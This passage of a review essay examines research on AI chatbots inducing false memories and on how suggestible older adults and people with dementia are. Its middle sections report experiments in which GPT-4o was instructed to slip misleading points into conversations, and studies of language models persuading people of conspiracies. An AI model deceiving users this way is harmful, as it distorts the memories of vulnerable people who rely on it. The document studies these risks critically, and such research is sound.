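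They also scored confidence in each false memory, from 1 for an answer just above the midpoint to 3 for "definitely yes". The immediate averages were 0.48 for the control group, 0.84 for the survey group, 0.81 for the scripted-chatbot group and 1.02 for the generative-chatbot group. All three questioned groups scored reliably higher than the control group but did not differ reliably from one another. After a week, the generative-chatbot group averaged 1.12, reliably above the control group (0.68) and the scripted-chatbot group (0.79). Its lead over the survey group (0.78) fell just short of significance.

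Every false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros for cases with no false memory. The averages therefore rise when more people accept a false detail as well as when people become surer of it, so they do not establish that the chatbot made any particular false memory feel more certain. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups, immediately and after a week.

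### A misleading chat and a misleading summary

A later experiment, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), came closer to separating the effect of conversation from that of text. It compared a chatbot that inserted false information into a discussion with a written summary that also contained false information. Loftus and several others on the team had also worked on the robbery study.

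*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 people, with an average age of 35, each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short distraction task, they were randomly assigned to five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. Two groups read a GPT-4o summary of the article, accurate for one group and misleading for the other. The last two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and mixed false points with true ones for the other. Everyone then looked at 15 points, five of them false, and said whether each had appeared in the original article.

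An unsigned blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, gives an example of how the misleading chatbot worked. During a conversation about shoplifting, it mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then asked the participant about the balance between security and privacy. Like the question about the car, this invites the person to think about something else while taking the false part for granted.

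People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points of any group and recognised the fewest true ones. According to the blog post, they had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group, but the post is sensational and a weak source for a number. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that the misleading summary also increased false memories. Hedrih adds that this increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, a comparison of two groups will usually detect a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation but will often miss a smaller one.

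This experiment also included groups who had an honest chatbot or an honest summary, whereas everyone who talked to a chatbot in the robbery experiment received false information. People who talked to the honest chatbot reported fewer false points than those who talked to the misleading one, so the harm does not come simply from discussing something with an AI.

The comparison between the misleading chat and the misleading summary is harder to interpret. A summary can state a false point once, whereas a chatbot can return to it and ask for the reader's opinion. A fair test would match how often people encountered each false point and how long they spent on it, and would include a human discussion partner who introduced the same false points. Without those controls, the result supports only the conclusion that a false claim someone discusses with a chatbot may mislead them more than one they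 read in passing.

After the misleading chat, people were less confident of the true points than people in the honest groups, a finding with no counterpart in the robbery study. For someone who already distrusts their memory, this might matter as much as the false details, because a person who doubts a correct recollection is easier to talk out of it. However, the experiment tested people immediately and used articles unrelated to their own lives.

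### Losing track of who had the idea

An AI can also confuse people about the past without saying anything false. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) studied whether people remember which ideas and sentences were their own and which came from a chatbot. Their 184 participants, all healthy adults between 19 and 75, wrote down five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They had to come up with the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copy them from a chatbot for the other half. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model whose only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Participants then wrote a sentence about each idea, again either alone or with the chatbot.

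About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, then answered the same question about the wording. They identified the source of the idea correctly 92.4% of the time when both the idea and the wording were their own, and 79.3% of the time when both had come from the chatbot. They were much less accurate when the sources were mixed, scoring 64.0% when the chatbot had written up the person's own idea and 37.7% when the person had written up the chatbot's idea.

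Guessing between two answers would produce a score of about 50%, so a score of 37.7% means that people usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own once they had put it into their own words. Source monitoring predicts this error, because writing the sentence leaves traces of the person's own thinking. Participants also overestimated their performance, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Something similar could happen in reminiscence. Suppose a companion suggests that a woman's family used to go to the coast on Sundays, and she responds by describing the train, the sandwiches and her father's hat. A week later she may remember that the description was hers but forget that the companion had suggested the outings. Her own details would then make the suggestion harder to trace. Zindulka and colleagues didn't test this; their participants were remembering who had proposed an idea, not recalling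 events from their lives.

They also did not include a human partner. They note that earlier research found comparable errors when people brainstormed or recalled things together, with some participants unknowingly claiming other people's ideas. The experiment is therefore good evidence that working with an AI makes sources harder to remember than working alone does, but it cannot show that an AI is worse than a colleague or a sister. The finding does suggest one practical difference from the robbery study, where the false details came with emphatic claims about evidence. Here an ordinary assistant caused confusion by supplying suggestions that people then developed.

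### Deepfakes and plain text

Deepfakes are a good test of whether new technology distorts memory more than older media do. A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's face or voice with another's, often convincingly. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such videos create more false memories than a short written description. The 436 participants, whose average age was 25, answered questions about six film remakes. Four were real and two did not exist. The invented ones included *The Matrix* with Will Smith and *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

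Each participant read a sentence or two about every film and watched clips of three. The clips of fictitious remakes were deepfakes. On average, 49% of participants reported remembering the fictitious remakes, and some remembered them as better than the originals. But the deepfakes were no more effective at producing false memories than the text alone.

The 49% figure depends on a broad definition of false memory. Murphy and colleagues counted people who said they had seen the remake, seen clips or trailers, or only heard of it, but not those who were unsure. Someone who had just read that Will Smith starred in *The Matrix* might say they had heard of the film without remembering anything in particular. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people formed a rich false memory, and it should not be compared with the 36.4% from the robbery experiment. The comparison between video and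 text is more trustworthy because the researchers scored both in the same way.

An earlier study by Murphy and Flynn had a similar result. They presented fabricated news stories as text, text with a photograph, or deepfakes, and asked people whether they remembered the events happening. Murphy and colleagues report that the deepfakes did not reliably increase false memories compared with the simpler formats, even though participants rated them as highly convincing. The scoping review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* lists the study's outcomes as self-reported false memories and their vividness, so the study has some of the same difficulty in deciding what counts as remembering.

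These findings don't settle the question for chatbots, because a video clip can't answer a viewer who doubts it or say that the records contradict them. But they show that realism alone doesn't guarantee a stronger effect. A sentence that states a plausible falsehood can distort memory as much as an elaborate fake, perhaps because people readily imagine the details. An AI companion's warm voice or lifelike face may therefore matter less than what it tells the user.

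The choice of comparison also explains why Murphy and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of the research group behind the two chatbot studies, which found that AI-edited pictures and videos at most roughly doubled false recollections. That group compared altered images with unaltered ones, while Murphy and colleagues compared fake videos with fake text. Both results can be true, because altered pictures can mislead people more than accurate pictures do but no more than a false caption does.

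On its page about its three studies, the MIT Media Lab concludes that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The studies support a weaker claim. They compared AI with no intervention, questionnaires, written summaries and unedited images, but not with a determined human interviewer, the standard psychologists have long used to judge how far suggestion can go.

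### Newer models and missing participants

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the robbery experiment or of *Slip Through the Chat*. Both used models that OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable ones. A newer model might deceive more skilfully when instructed to, but it might also invent less unprompted, so the published rates could be too high or too low for current systems.

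Studies of deception by other models have mostly measured what people believe. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies that measured how much participants' belief in a conspiracy theory they were unsure about changed after they discussed it with a language model that argued for or against it. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers authorised GPT-4.5 to give false information to change people's answers to questions. Neither design measures false memory, because a person can come to believe something without remembering having witnessed anything. Still, an AI that can talk someone into a belief may well be able to affect their memories.

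There is some direct evidence about which users a chatbot misleads most. In the robbery study, Chan and colleagues found more false memories among people with less experience of chatbots, people with more experience of AI in general, and people more interested in crime investigations. The first two results seem to conflict, but Chan and colleagues suggest that someone can know AI well without having learned how chatbots go wrong. The two measures may also overlap, in which case a statistical model can give them opposite signs that mean little. The model contained 17 predictors, enough to produce about one significant result by chance. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports that more educated people were slightly more prone to false memories in *Slip Through the Chat*, but the robbery study found no reliable link with education (P = 0.304).

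Age made no reliable difference (P = 0.288), and the estimate leaned slightly towards fewer false memories in older participants. This is very little evidence about frail users, because the participants had found a study online, followed its instructions for at least half an hour and typed answers to a chatbot. The researchers also excluded and replaced 39 people who failed attention checks. This is a normal way to screen out careless volunteers, but it would also remove many people who lose track of instructions because their memory or attention is failing, and their results would matter most here.

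The other experiments have the same limitation. Zindulka and colleagues included some people in their seventies, but their participants' average age was just under 40, and in *Slip Through the Chat* it was 35. No chatbot experiment on false memory appears to have specifically recruited older adults, or anyone with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The percentages in this section describe healthy adults, most of them decades younger than the typical person with dementia, remembering things they had seen or read at most a week earlier.

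## Are older adults easier to mislead?

Age made no reliable difference in the robbery experiment, but people who sign up for paid online studies don't represent older people well. Psychologists have compared how younger and older adults respond to misleading information since at least the 1980s, using films, slides and written accounts instead of chatbots. On average, healthy older adults accept more false details than younger adults. The gap varies widely between experiments, though, and very few researchers have measured how much larger it is for people diagnosed with MCI or Alzheimer's disease.

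### The average difference

The meta-analysis by Huan and colleagues has the widest scope. They searched seven databases up to April 2024 for experiments in English or Chinese, including unpublished theses. They kept 150 articles from 15,496 records, which gave them 414 effect sizes. They analysed spontaneous false memories, mostly from word lists, separately from those that followed a suggestion, such as a misleading question or an instruction to imagine an event. A positive Hedges' g means more false memories in the older group or, in the comparisons with patients, in the group with a diagnosis.

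Many of the articles report several results from one study, and counting each as independent evidence would make the average look more certain than it is. Huan and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which accounts separately for chance differences between participants, differences between results within a study, and differences between studies. The table gives their four main averages. The 95% interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

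| Groups compared | Type of false memory | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Effects (studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older and younger adults | Spontaneous | 0.538 | 0.432 to 0.644 | 240 (147) |
| Healthy older and younger adults | After suggestion | 0.460 | 0.255 to 0.665 | 118 (83) |
| People with MCI or Alzheimer's disease and healthy older adults | Spontaneous | 0.486 | 0.053 to 0.919 | 48 (30) |
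| People with MCI or Alzheimer's disease and healthy older adults | After suggestion | 0.608 | −0.286 to 1.502 | 8 (8) |

For healthy ageing, the most relevant figure is the effect size of 0.460. If scores in both age groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen older adult would have a higher false-memory score than a randomly chosen younger adult about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no age difference. The limits of the interval correspond to 57% and 68%. The difference is real but modest, since the younger adult would still have the higher score more than a third of the time.

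Some of this gap may arise because older adults are more ready to say yes. In the studies of spontaneous false memory, they also accepted more new items unrelated to what they had studied (g = 0.257). Huan and colleagues report no equivalent check for the studies of suggestion.

Results also vary widely around this average from one experiment to another. Chance differences between participants account for only about 8% of the variation in the results on suggestion. The variance estimates imply that the true age difference has a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 across experimental settings. If those true differences are normally distributed around the average of 0.460, younger adults would be more suggestible than older adults in about 30% of settings.

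There are also signs of publication bias. Small studies tended to report larger age differences than big ones (P < 0.001 on Egger's test, which looks for this pattern). This could be because small studies that found no difference went unpublished, or for another reason, such as small studies using stronger suggestions. Huan and colleagues included theses but did not ask individual researchers for unpublished data. Leaving out one extreme result lowered the average only slightly, to 0.435, but that doesn't account for missing studies. The true average may well be somewhat below 0.460.

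An earlier meta-analysis, *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults* (Wylie, Patihis and colleagues, 2014), also found that older adults were more susceptible to misleading information. *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation* (Guo, Peng and Zhu, 2025) reports that the earlier analysis covered 1,415 older and 2,119 younger adults, and describes the effect as moderate. Both meta-analyses probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate bodies of evidence would be.

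### The gap in a single experiment

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 30 students in Beijing, with an average age of 23, and 30 older residents, with an average age of 70. The participants looked at pictures of six events, including a robbery. An hour later they read an account of each event, supposedly from another participant, with some details changed. In one picture, a girl put three cups of tea on a tray next to an ashtray, but the account replaced the ashtray with a coaster. The participants then chose between the detail they had seen, the one they had read about and a new one.

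The younger group chose the true detail, which they had seen, 57% of the time and the misleading one, which they had read, 36% of the time. The older group chose the misleading detail more often than the true one (52% versus 36%).

General forgetfulness explains only a little of this. When the account had described a detail correctly, younger adults chose each wrong answer 13% of the time on average, and older adults 16%. Subtracting these error rates leaves an effect of 23 percentage points in the younger group and 36 in the older one. Both figures probably overstate the misinformation effect, because the account had reminded participants of the correct answers to the comparison questions. But both groups got this reminder, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them.

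The age difference in this experiment was 1.63 standard deviations, more than three times the average that Huan and colleagues report. This may be partly because each person answered 96 questions about misleading details, which evens out lucky and unlucky guesses and so reduces the spread within each group. If each person had answered only four questions, the same gap in percentage points would be smaller in standard deviations. Effect sizes from different experiments are therefore only roughly comparable, even when the experiments test the same effect.

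Guo and colleagues were mainly interested in whether striking details are harder to displace. They cite a classic experiment by Loftus in which only 2 of 46 people accepted a false colour for a stolen wallet, presumably because everyone had been watching it. To measure how striking each detail in their pictures was, Guo and colleagues asked a separate group of younger and older adults to rate how much it caught their attention, from one to six. With each extra point, the rate of false memories was about 9 percentage points lower among younger adults, but only about 4 points lower among older adults. When the account had not been misleading, striking details helped both groups about equally.

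This result weighs against the assumption that memories of major life events are safe from suggestion in old age, but the experiment was very different from real life. Participants saw pictures of strangers for four and a half seconds, and they had never told anyone about details such as the ashtray. Rehearsal and personal importance might protect memories of a wedding day in ways that this experiment could not detect.

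However, strong memories do not always narrow the age gap in false memories. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Marche and colleagues (2002) in which some people watched a slide sequence repeatedly until they could recall it perfectly, and others saw it once. Older adults reported more false memories than younger adults after repeated viewing, but fewer after a single viewing. Results like these help explain why the age gap varies so much around the average.

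After the first test, Guo and colleagues showed the picture sequences again and asked participants to choose between the original version of each changed picture and the misleading one. Older adults kept 81% of their true memories, and younger adults kept 91%. Both groups kept about two thirds of their false memories (66% and 64%) and corrected the rest. Some of those corrections must have been lucky guesses, since participants had only two pictures to choose from. Still, seeing an event's surroundings again seems to help healthy older people recover what they saw, and real photographs from the day of an event might do the same in reminiscence.

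### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Huan and colleagues tested whether the age difference in suggestibility depends on how an experiment is set up. Each P value in the table is for the differences between the rows of that comparison.

| Feature of the experiment | Age difference (g) | 95% interval | Effects | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final test: recognition | 0.602 | 0.345 to 0.859 | 67 | 0.050 |
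| Final test: recall | 0.212 | −0.082 to 0.506 | 49 | |
| Original event: picture with sound | 0.651 | 0.394 to 0.908 | 63 | 0.012 |
| Original event: picture alone | 0.154 | −0.132 to 0.441 | 52 | |
| Original event: slides or photographs | 0.751 | 0.379 to 1.122 | 26 | 0.044 |
| Original event: video | 0.569 | 0.323 to 0.815 | 54 | |
| Original event: story | −0.094 | −0.648 to 0.460 | 11 | |
| Misinformation: written account | 0.388 | 0.051 to 0.725 | 48 | 0.729 |
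| Misinformation: question | 0.301 | −0.108 to 0.710 | 30 | |
| Misinformation: photograph | 0.618 | −0.059 to 1.296 | 11 | |

Huan and colleagues ran 14 tests of this kind on the suggestion studies. Even if none of the features mattered, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one test would produce a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The results near that threshold are therefore better read as tentative evidence.

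Older adults made more errors than younger ones on recognition tests, where people accept or reject a suggested answer, but not reliably more on recall tests, where they produce their own. A companion that asks "Was Aunt Rose at the wedding?" is in effect giving a recognition test, while "Who came to the wedding?" tests recall. A likely reason for the difference is that a suggested detail feels familiar when someone mentions it again, and older people rely more on familiarity. This favours open questions, but the evidence is thin, since the interval for the difference between the two kinds of test runs from −0.001 to 0.781. Older people may also make few recall errors simply because they say less, so a man who doesn't mention Aunt Rose unprompted might still say yes when his daughter asks about her.

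The result for sound concerns how people experienced the original event. It does not show that a companion with a voice misleads older people more than one that types. Huan and colleagues suggest that rich material gives a false detail more to attach to, and that older adults are less able to work out afterwards where the detail came from. Real events come with sights and sounds, so on this account they resemble the condition with the larger age difference. But the experiments with sound probably differed from the silent ones in other ways. There was also no sign of an age difference when the original event was a story, although that finding rests on only 11 results.

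The age gap did not differ reliably with how the misinformation was presented (P = 0.729), although Huan and colleagues list this among the influences in their summary. Questions, written accounts and photographs may still differ in how well they mislead people overall, but none clearly put older adults at a greater disadvantage than the others did. The intervals are wide enough to hide sizeable differences, particularly for photographs, and no category covers a conversation partner that replies. The age gap also did not differ reliably between people tested within an hour and those tested after more than a day, though we can infer little from either delay about memories that are sixty years old.

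The clearest result is that the age difference was smaller in studies whose older participants had more education (P < 0.001). The fitted difference is about 0.7 when they averaged 15 years of education and close to zero when they averaged 17. Two more years of schooling alone are unlikely to cause such a large drop. Highly educated volunteers may also be healthier and more used to tests, and the analysis compares studies, not individuals. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the older group had almost three fewer years of education than the students, but the age difference remained after adjusting for this.

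The gap was also larger in studies whose older participants had a higher average age, rising on the fitted line from about 0.39 at age 70 to about 0.96 at age 80. Wylie and colleagues found the same trend. If it holds for individuals, people in their eighties are at considerably greater risk than the overall average suggests. However, the gap was also larger when the *younger* participants were older, and it should have been smaller if suggestibility rose steadily with age. Other differences between the studies may therefore contribute to the trend. Groups of 80-year-olds are also more likely to include people with early, undiagnosed impairment.

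### Why some people resist suggestion better

Older adults vary widely, but memory errors generally become more common with age. *False memories with age* (Devitt and Schacter, 2016) traces this rise to two changes. Older adults bind details less strongly to their source and setting, a process that depends heavily on the hippocampus. They also check their memories less well during recall, which depends on the prefrontal cortex.

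An experiment by Lyle and colleagues shows weak binding. People saw or imagined objects such as a magnifying glass, and later judged whether they had seen similar-looking ones such as a lollipop. Older adults claimed to have seen the lollipop more often than younger adults did, but were less likely to place it where the magnifying glass had been, as if they remembered the shape without its location. A detail remembered without its context is easy to assign to the wrong occasion. That would explain why someone who watched a thief steal a necklace, and later heard that it was a ring, might remember seeing a ring.

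Neither change is inevitable at a given age. Devitt and Schacter cite studies in which older adults with well-preserved executive function, the set of abilities used to plan and to control attention, were no more prone to false memories than college students, although another study had a conflicting result. They also report that the age difference in remembering sources disappeared when experimenters encouraged older people to think about how an item related to its setting as they learned it. Because this has to happen during learning, it can help with new memories but not old ones.

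Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, reviewed nine studies that measured both people's cognitive abilities and their response to misinformation. In 21 of 23 findings, people who scored higher on a test of a cognitive ability were at least somewhat less susceptible. Eleven of the findings come from a single study of 436 people, so the tally makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

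The protection was also small. The strongest correlations with susceptibility were about −0.35, for abstract reasoning and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Differences in either ability therefore account for about 12% of the differences in susceptibility. In two of the studies, working memory helped only under particular conditions, such as when the original scene was visually demanding. Brassil and colleagues also point out that misinformation misleads even people with highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare ability to recall almost every day of one's life in detail.

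Vocabulary and verbal reasoning were linked to resistance to suggestion less strongly and less consistently than abstract reasoning was. This fits the age difference in suggestibility, since in healthy ageing vocabulary usually holds up while abstract reasoning and working memory decline. A well-spoken user may therefore be more suggestible than she sounds.

However, applying the review to older people takes some guesswork. The average age was under 35 in the eight studies that reported it, and Brassil and colleagues excluded studies in which every participant had a clinical condition. A weak correlation among students also doesn't rule out a strong one among people whose abilities have declined substantially.

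### The fear of seeming forgetful

Part of the age difference may come from the experiments themselves. Stereotype threat is the worry that one's performance will confirm a negative belief about one's group, and older people taking a memory test may worry about confirming that memory declines with age. Mazerolle, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat* that this worry makes older adults more prone to false memories. If so, laboratory studies overstate how suggestible older people are when nobody is testing them.

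There are two main theories of how the worry might affect memory. In one, it uses up the mental resources needed to check where a memory came from, which should increase errors. In the other, it makes people concentrate on avoiding mistakes, so they might reject more false details but also more true ones.

Mazerolle and colleagues found six relevant experiments, with conflicting results. In the earliest of the three that used word lists, Thomas and Dubois had older adults read an article about either memory decline or language research. Those who read about memory decline falsely recognised more words. Wong and Gallo used a similar method but warned participants about the nature of the lists. Their threatened participants accepted fewer false words, but also fewer of the words they had studied, which suggests they were more cautious. A later experiment with 166 older adults again found more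 false recognition under threat, with or without a warning.

The other three used eyewitness tests, which are closer to the question of suggestion. In one, by Thomas and colleagues, threatened older adults gave fewer correct answers about details on which they had been misled, but they left more answers blank. In another by the same team, threat had no effect on accuracy, and unthreatened older adults were worse than threatened ones at saying where details had come from. Henkel found that people told that older adults usually made errors on the test did not change more answers than people given ordinary instructions. Both younger and older adults changed more answers when told that they had made errors themselves.

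Mazerolle and colleagues think that differences in methods and participants can reconcile these results. They may be right, but two theories that predict opposite effects could fit almost any pattern in six experiments. Smith and Thomas, who co-wrote the review, also led four of those experiments. The evidence suggests that the way a tester introduces a task can affect older people's answers, but it is too weak to explain away an age difference that appears across 83 studies.

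Henkel's result may matter more for AI companions than the effect of the stereotype does. A companion that tells a user she has made mistakes could lead her to abandon true memories along with false ones. For the same reason, opening each chat with a memory quiz may be a poor way to find out what someone remembers.

### Adding a diagnosis

Huan and colleagues found only eight studies that compared the effect of suggestion on healthy older adults and on people with MCI or Alzheimer's disease. The patients had more false memories, with an average difference of 0.608. This difference is larger than the one between healthy older and younger adults, but it was not statistically significant because its confidence interval, −0.286 to 1.502, includes zero.

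Converted as before, the average means a randomly chosen patient would have a higher false-memory score than a randomly chosen healthy older adult about 67% of the time. The interval runs from 42%, which would make patients slightly harder to mislead, to 86%, which would make them far easier to mislead, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

This result therefore does not prove that dementia makes people more suggestible. It also does not support the claim that patients are about as suggestible as their healthy peers, which would require a narrow interval close to zero. This interval is wide and centred well above zero. With 32 studies that varied as much as these eight, the interval would be less than half as wide, and the same average would be clearly above zero.

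Huan and colleagues conclude that patients had significantly more spontaneous false memories than healthy older adults but not significantly more after suggestion. The difference between the two averages was well within the range of chance when they compared them directly (P = 0.460), so these results do not show that dementia affects one kind of error and spares the other. The average for suggestion is the higher of the two, but it is based on 8 results, compared with 48 for spontaneous errors. The finding for spontaneous errors is also fragile, because without one outlying study the average falls from 0.486 to 0.333 and its interval just includes zero. The loss of true memories is much more certain. In the studies of spontaneous errors, patients remembered far fewer of the items they had studied than healthy older adults did (g = −1.181).

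The eight results on suggestion also vary far more than chance would explain. The test for publication bias was positive here too, although it is hard to interpret with so few studies. Huan and colleagues combined MCI with Alzheimer's disease because there was too little research to separate them, and they acknowledge that this may hide differences between the two. If people with MCI tend to remember a misleading remark and those with more advanced Alzheimer's disease soon forget it, the average describes neither group well. Separating the two groups means looking at how severe the patients' impairment was in each experiment and how soon they were tested after the suggestion.

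## Suggestion experiments with people who have Alzheimer's disease

Huan and colleagues mark the studies they included with asterisks in their reference list, but the list doesn't show which analysis each one entered. Judging by the titles, six are probably among the eight studies behind the average of 0.608. Two of the six concern imagination inflation, in which imagining an action makes people more likely to remember having done it. *The imagination inflation effect in healthy older adults* (O'Connor, Deason and colleagues, 2015) also tested patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, and *Cue-utilization in the Imagination Inflation Effect Paradigm in Older Adults* (Clark, Daley and colleagues, 2022) tested people with MCI. Three more, by Dalla Barba and colleagues (1999) and by Mammarella and Fairfield (2006 and 2009), concern patients' ability to tell where a memory came from. The sixth,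 by Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005), concerns what people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease learn from fiction.

None of these titles suggests an experiment like the one with the barn. If these are the right six papers, the average mostly reflects how well patients separate what happened from what they imagined or read, and we can learn little from it about leading questions. That ability still matters for AI companions, which often ask people to picture the past.

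### Imagining an action and remembering doing it

El Haj and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Connor and colleagues that took place over two sessions. In the first session, participants listened to short instructions such as "fold this paper". They carried out some of the actions, imagined carrying out others, and only listened to the instructions for the rest. In the second session, they imagined some of the same actions and some new ones. They then judged whether they had performed each action in the first session. Imagining an action in the second session made the patients more likely to say, wrongly, that they had performed it in the first.

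The experimenters asked the patients to picture folding the paper but never told them they had folded it. The patients remembered enough of what they had pictured for it to affect the test. The result shows that people with mild Alzheimer's disease can mistake an imagined action for a real one. It doesn't establish that they are more suggestible than their peers, because healthy people also make this mistake.

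An AI companion could easily create similar conditions. Suppose it reminds a man to take his evening tablets and describes the blue box by the sink. He pictures himself opening the box, but the telephone rings before he gets up. An hour later he may remember taking them. Nothing in the reminder was false, so a system that checked its own statements for accuracy would not detect the problem.

Clark and colleagues tested whether training could reduce such errors. Their 57 participants, aged 69 to 90, included healthy older adults and people with MCI. Some of the actions were everyday ones, such as filling a pillbox, and others were odd, such as one involving a toy duck. After being trained to use cues, participants with MCI correctly identified more of the everyday actions they had performed. But the training didn't change how often participants wrongly remembered performing an action. Helping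 people remember what they did may therefore not reduce their false memories.

### Remembering who said it

Patients have trouble identifying many kinds of source. El Haj and colleagues describe experiments in which patients struggled to say whether the experimenter or someone else had told them a fact, who had handled an object, and in which room they had come across an item. In another experiment, participants put some objects in a bag and imagined putting others there. The patients tended to claim they had really done what they had only imagined.

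*Misattribution Errors in Alzheimer's Disease* (Mitchell, Sullivan et al., 2006) measured how severe this problem can be even in mild disease. The study compared 16 patients, whose average age was 77, with 16 healthy people of the same average age. The patients averaged 25.4 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, attention, language and orientation, and the healthy group averaged 29.3. Everyone heard 44 trivia statements twice each, half in a woman's voice and half in a man's, with the word "female" or "male" before each statement and on the screen throughout. The experimenters had told them to memorise which voice read each statement.

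Healthy participants scored between 61% and 98%, and the patients between 36% and 64%. Guessing would give about 50%, so most patients did no better than someone who had not heard the recordings.

If a woman can't remember whether a man or a woman told her something, she probably won't remember whether a detail about her wedding came from her sister or from a companion. She can still reject a false detail if she remembers the wedding well enough to contradict it. Poor source memory becomes dangerous when her memory of the event has faded but she still remembers the suggestion.

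Patients may also mistake ease of understanding for memory. In *Conceptual fluency at test shifts recognition response bias in Alzheimer’s disease*, Gold, Marchant and colleagues (2007) tested 48 patients and 48 healthy older adults on ambiguous pictures. They concluded that patients relied too heavily on how easily a picture made sense when deciding whether they had seen it before. Language models write very readable sentences, and this could plausibly make an invented story feel familiar to a patient. However, the experiment used pictures, and nobody appears to have tested this with a chatbot's stories.

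### Repeated statements and belief

Most people are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This is probably because the statement feels familiar and they mistake familiarity for truth. Mitchell and colleagues tested the same patients for this effect with claims such as "It takes 4 hours to hard boil an ostrich egg". Participants saw and heard 22 statements, with no indication of which were true. Five minutes later, they judged these and 22 new ones. The table shows how often they answered "true".

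| Group | Statements heard earlier | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with mild Alzheimer's disease | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| Healthy older adults | 77% | 43% | 34 points |

Hearing a statement once raised the patients' belief in it about half as much as the healthy group's. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant (P about 0.06), although the abstract reports it as significant. Mitchell and colleagues expected a smaller effect in patients, on the theory that Alzheimer's disease weakens the sense of familiarity as well as memory for detail. The patients also said "true" more often to statements they had never heard, which left less room for repetition to increase their "true" answers.

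In a second task, the word "true" or "false" came before each of 44 statements, and participants tried to memorise the labels. Later they judged whether each statement was true or false without seeing its label. Patients did about as well as healthy participants on statements labelled true, but reliably worse on those labelled false. The averages in the paper imply that patients judged more than half of the statements labelled false to be true. They had apparently forgotten the label but still remembered the statement or found it familiar.

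Mitchell and colleagues see these results as two effects of the same illness. In their view, weak familiarity protects patients when a statement comes without a warning, but weak memory for context harms them when they need to remember a warning. The evidence for this contrast is thin. With 16 people in each group, a direct test did not find that the patients' disadvantage was significantly greater for false labels than for true ones. The second task also included no new statements, so it can't show whether hearing that a claim is false makes patients believe it more than never hearing it.

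Still, the result is a reason to be careful when correcting a patient. "Your son did not take your purse" repeats the accusation, and the patient may forget only the denial. "Your purse is in the kitchen drawer" avoids this problem. The experiment used trivia and covered minutes, so applying its result to personal life over days is an inference.

### When forgetting protects

Some word-list experiments support the idea that patients can forget a false detail too quickly for it to distort their memory. *Perceptual False Recognition in Alzheimer's Disease* (Budson, Daffner and colleagues, 2001) notes that earlier research found less false recognition of related words in patients than in healthy older adults. El Haj and colleagues report that Gilet and colleagues (2017) found that patients recalled the theme word missing from the list less often than controls. The title of the 2017 paper reports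 "intact semantic priming", which means that related words still activated one another in the patients' minds. The missing word had therefore probably become active and then faded.

The order of the words can change the result. El Haj and colleagues describe an experiment by Evrard and colleagues (2018) in which some lists began with the words most closely related to the missing one and others ended with them. Patients produced more false words than healthy people only when the closest words came last. One interpretation is that the missing word was still active when recall of those lists began.

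Huan and colleagues' pooled results on spontaneous errors fit this explanation. Patients made slightly fewer errors than healthy older adults on recall tests (g = −0.227), though the interval includes zero (−0.864 to 0.410). They made more errors on recognition tests (g = 0.587, interval 0.189 to 0.985). The overall difference between test types was not statistically significant (P = 0.089), but the pattern makes sense if a faint memory trace is too weak to bring a word to mind yet strong enough to make it seem familiar.

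The same analysis gives a rough check on whether severity matters. Patients' excess of false memories was larger in studies whose patients scored higher on the Mini-Mental State Examination, meaning they were less impaired (P = 0.029). On the fitted line, patients are about 0.67 standard deviations above healthy older adults in a study with an average score of 25, and about 0.33 below in a study with an average of 20. Huan and colleagues describe higher scores as protective in their discussion, but the coefficient in their table has the opposite sign. The coefficient fits the idea that severe forgetting reduces false memories as well as true ones. However, the line compares different studies rather than following the same people as they decline, and it comes from one of 18 such tests, so the result is suggestive at best.

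Forgetting should protect patients most from a false suggestion when they heard it only once, long ago, and nobody has repeated it or written it down. It doesn't protect them from acting on the suggestion before they forget it. A man who is wrongly persuaded at six o'clock that he hasn't taken his tablets may take a second dose five minutes later, even if he has forgotten the conversation by seven.

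### What repetition might do

Repetition could remove this protection. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment that Budson and colleagues published in 2000, in which participants studied the same word lists up to five times. After one presentation, patients were less likely than healthy older adults to claim that the missing theme word had been on the list, but after five they were more likely to. The proposed explanation is that familiarity builds up in patients, but slowly. Healthy people also remember the actual words better with each repetition, which lets them reject the missing one, while patients don't remember enough detail to do this.

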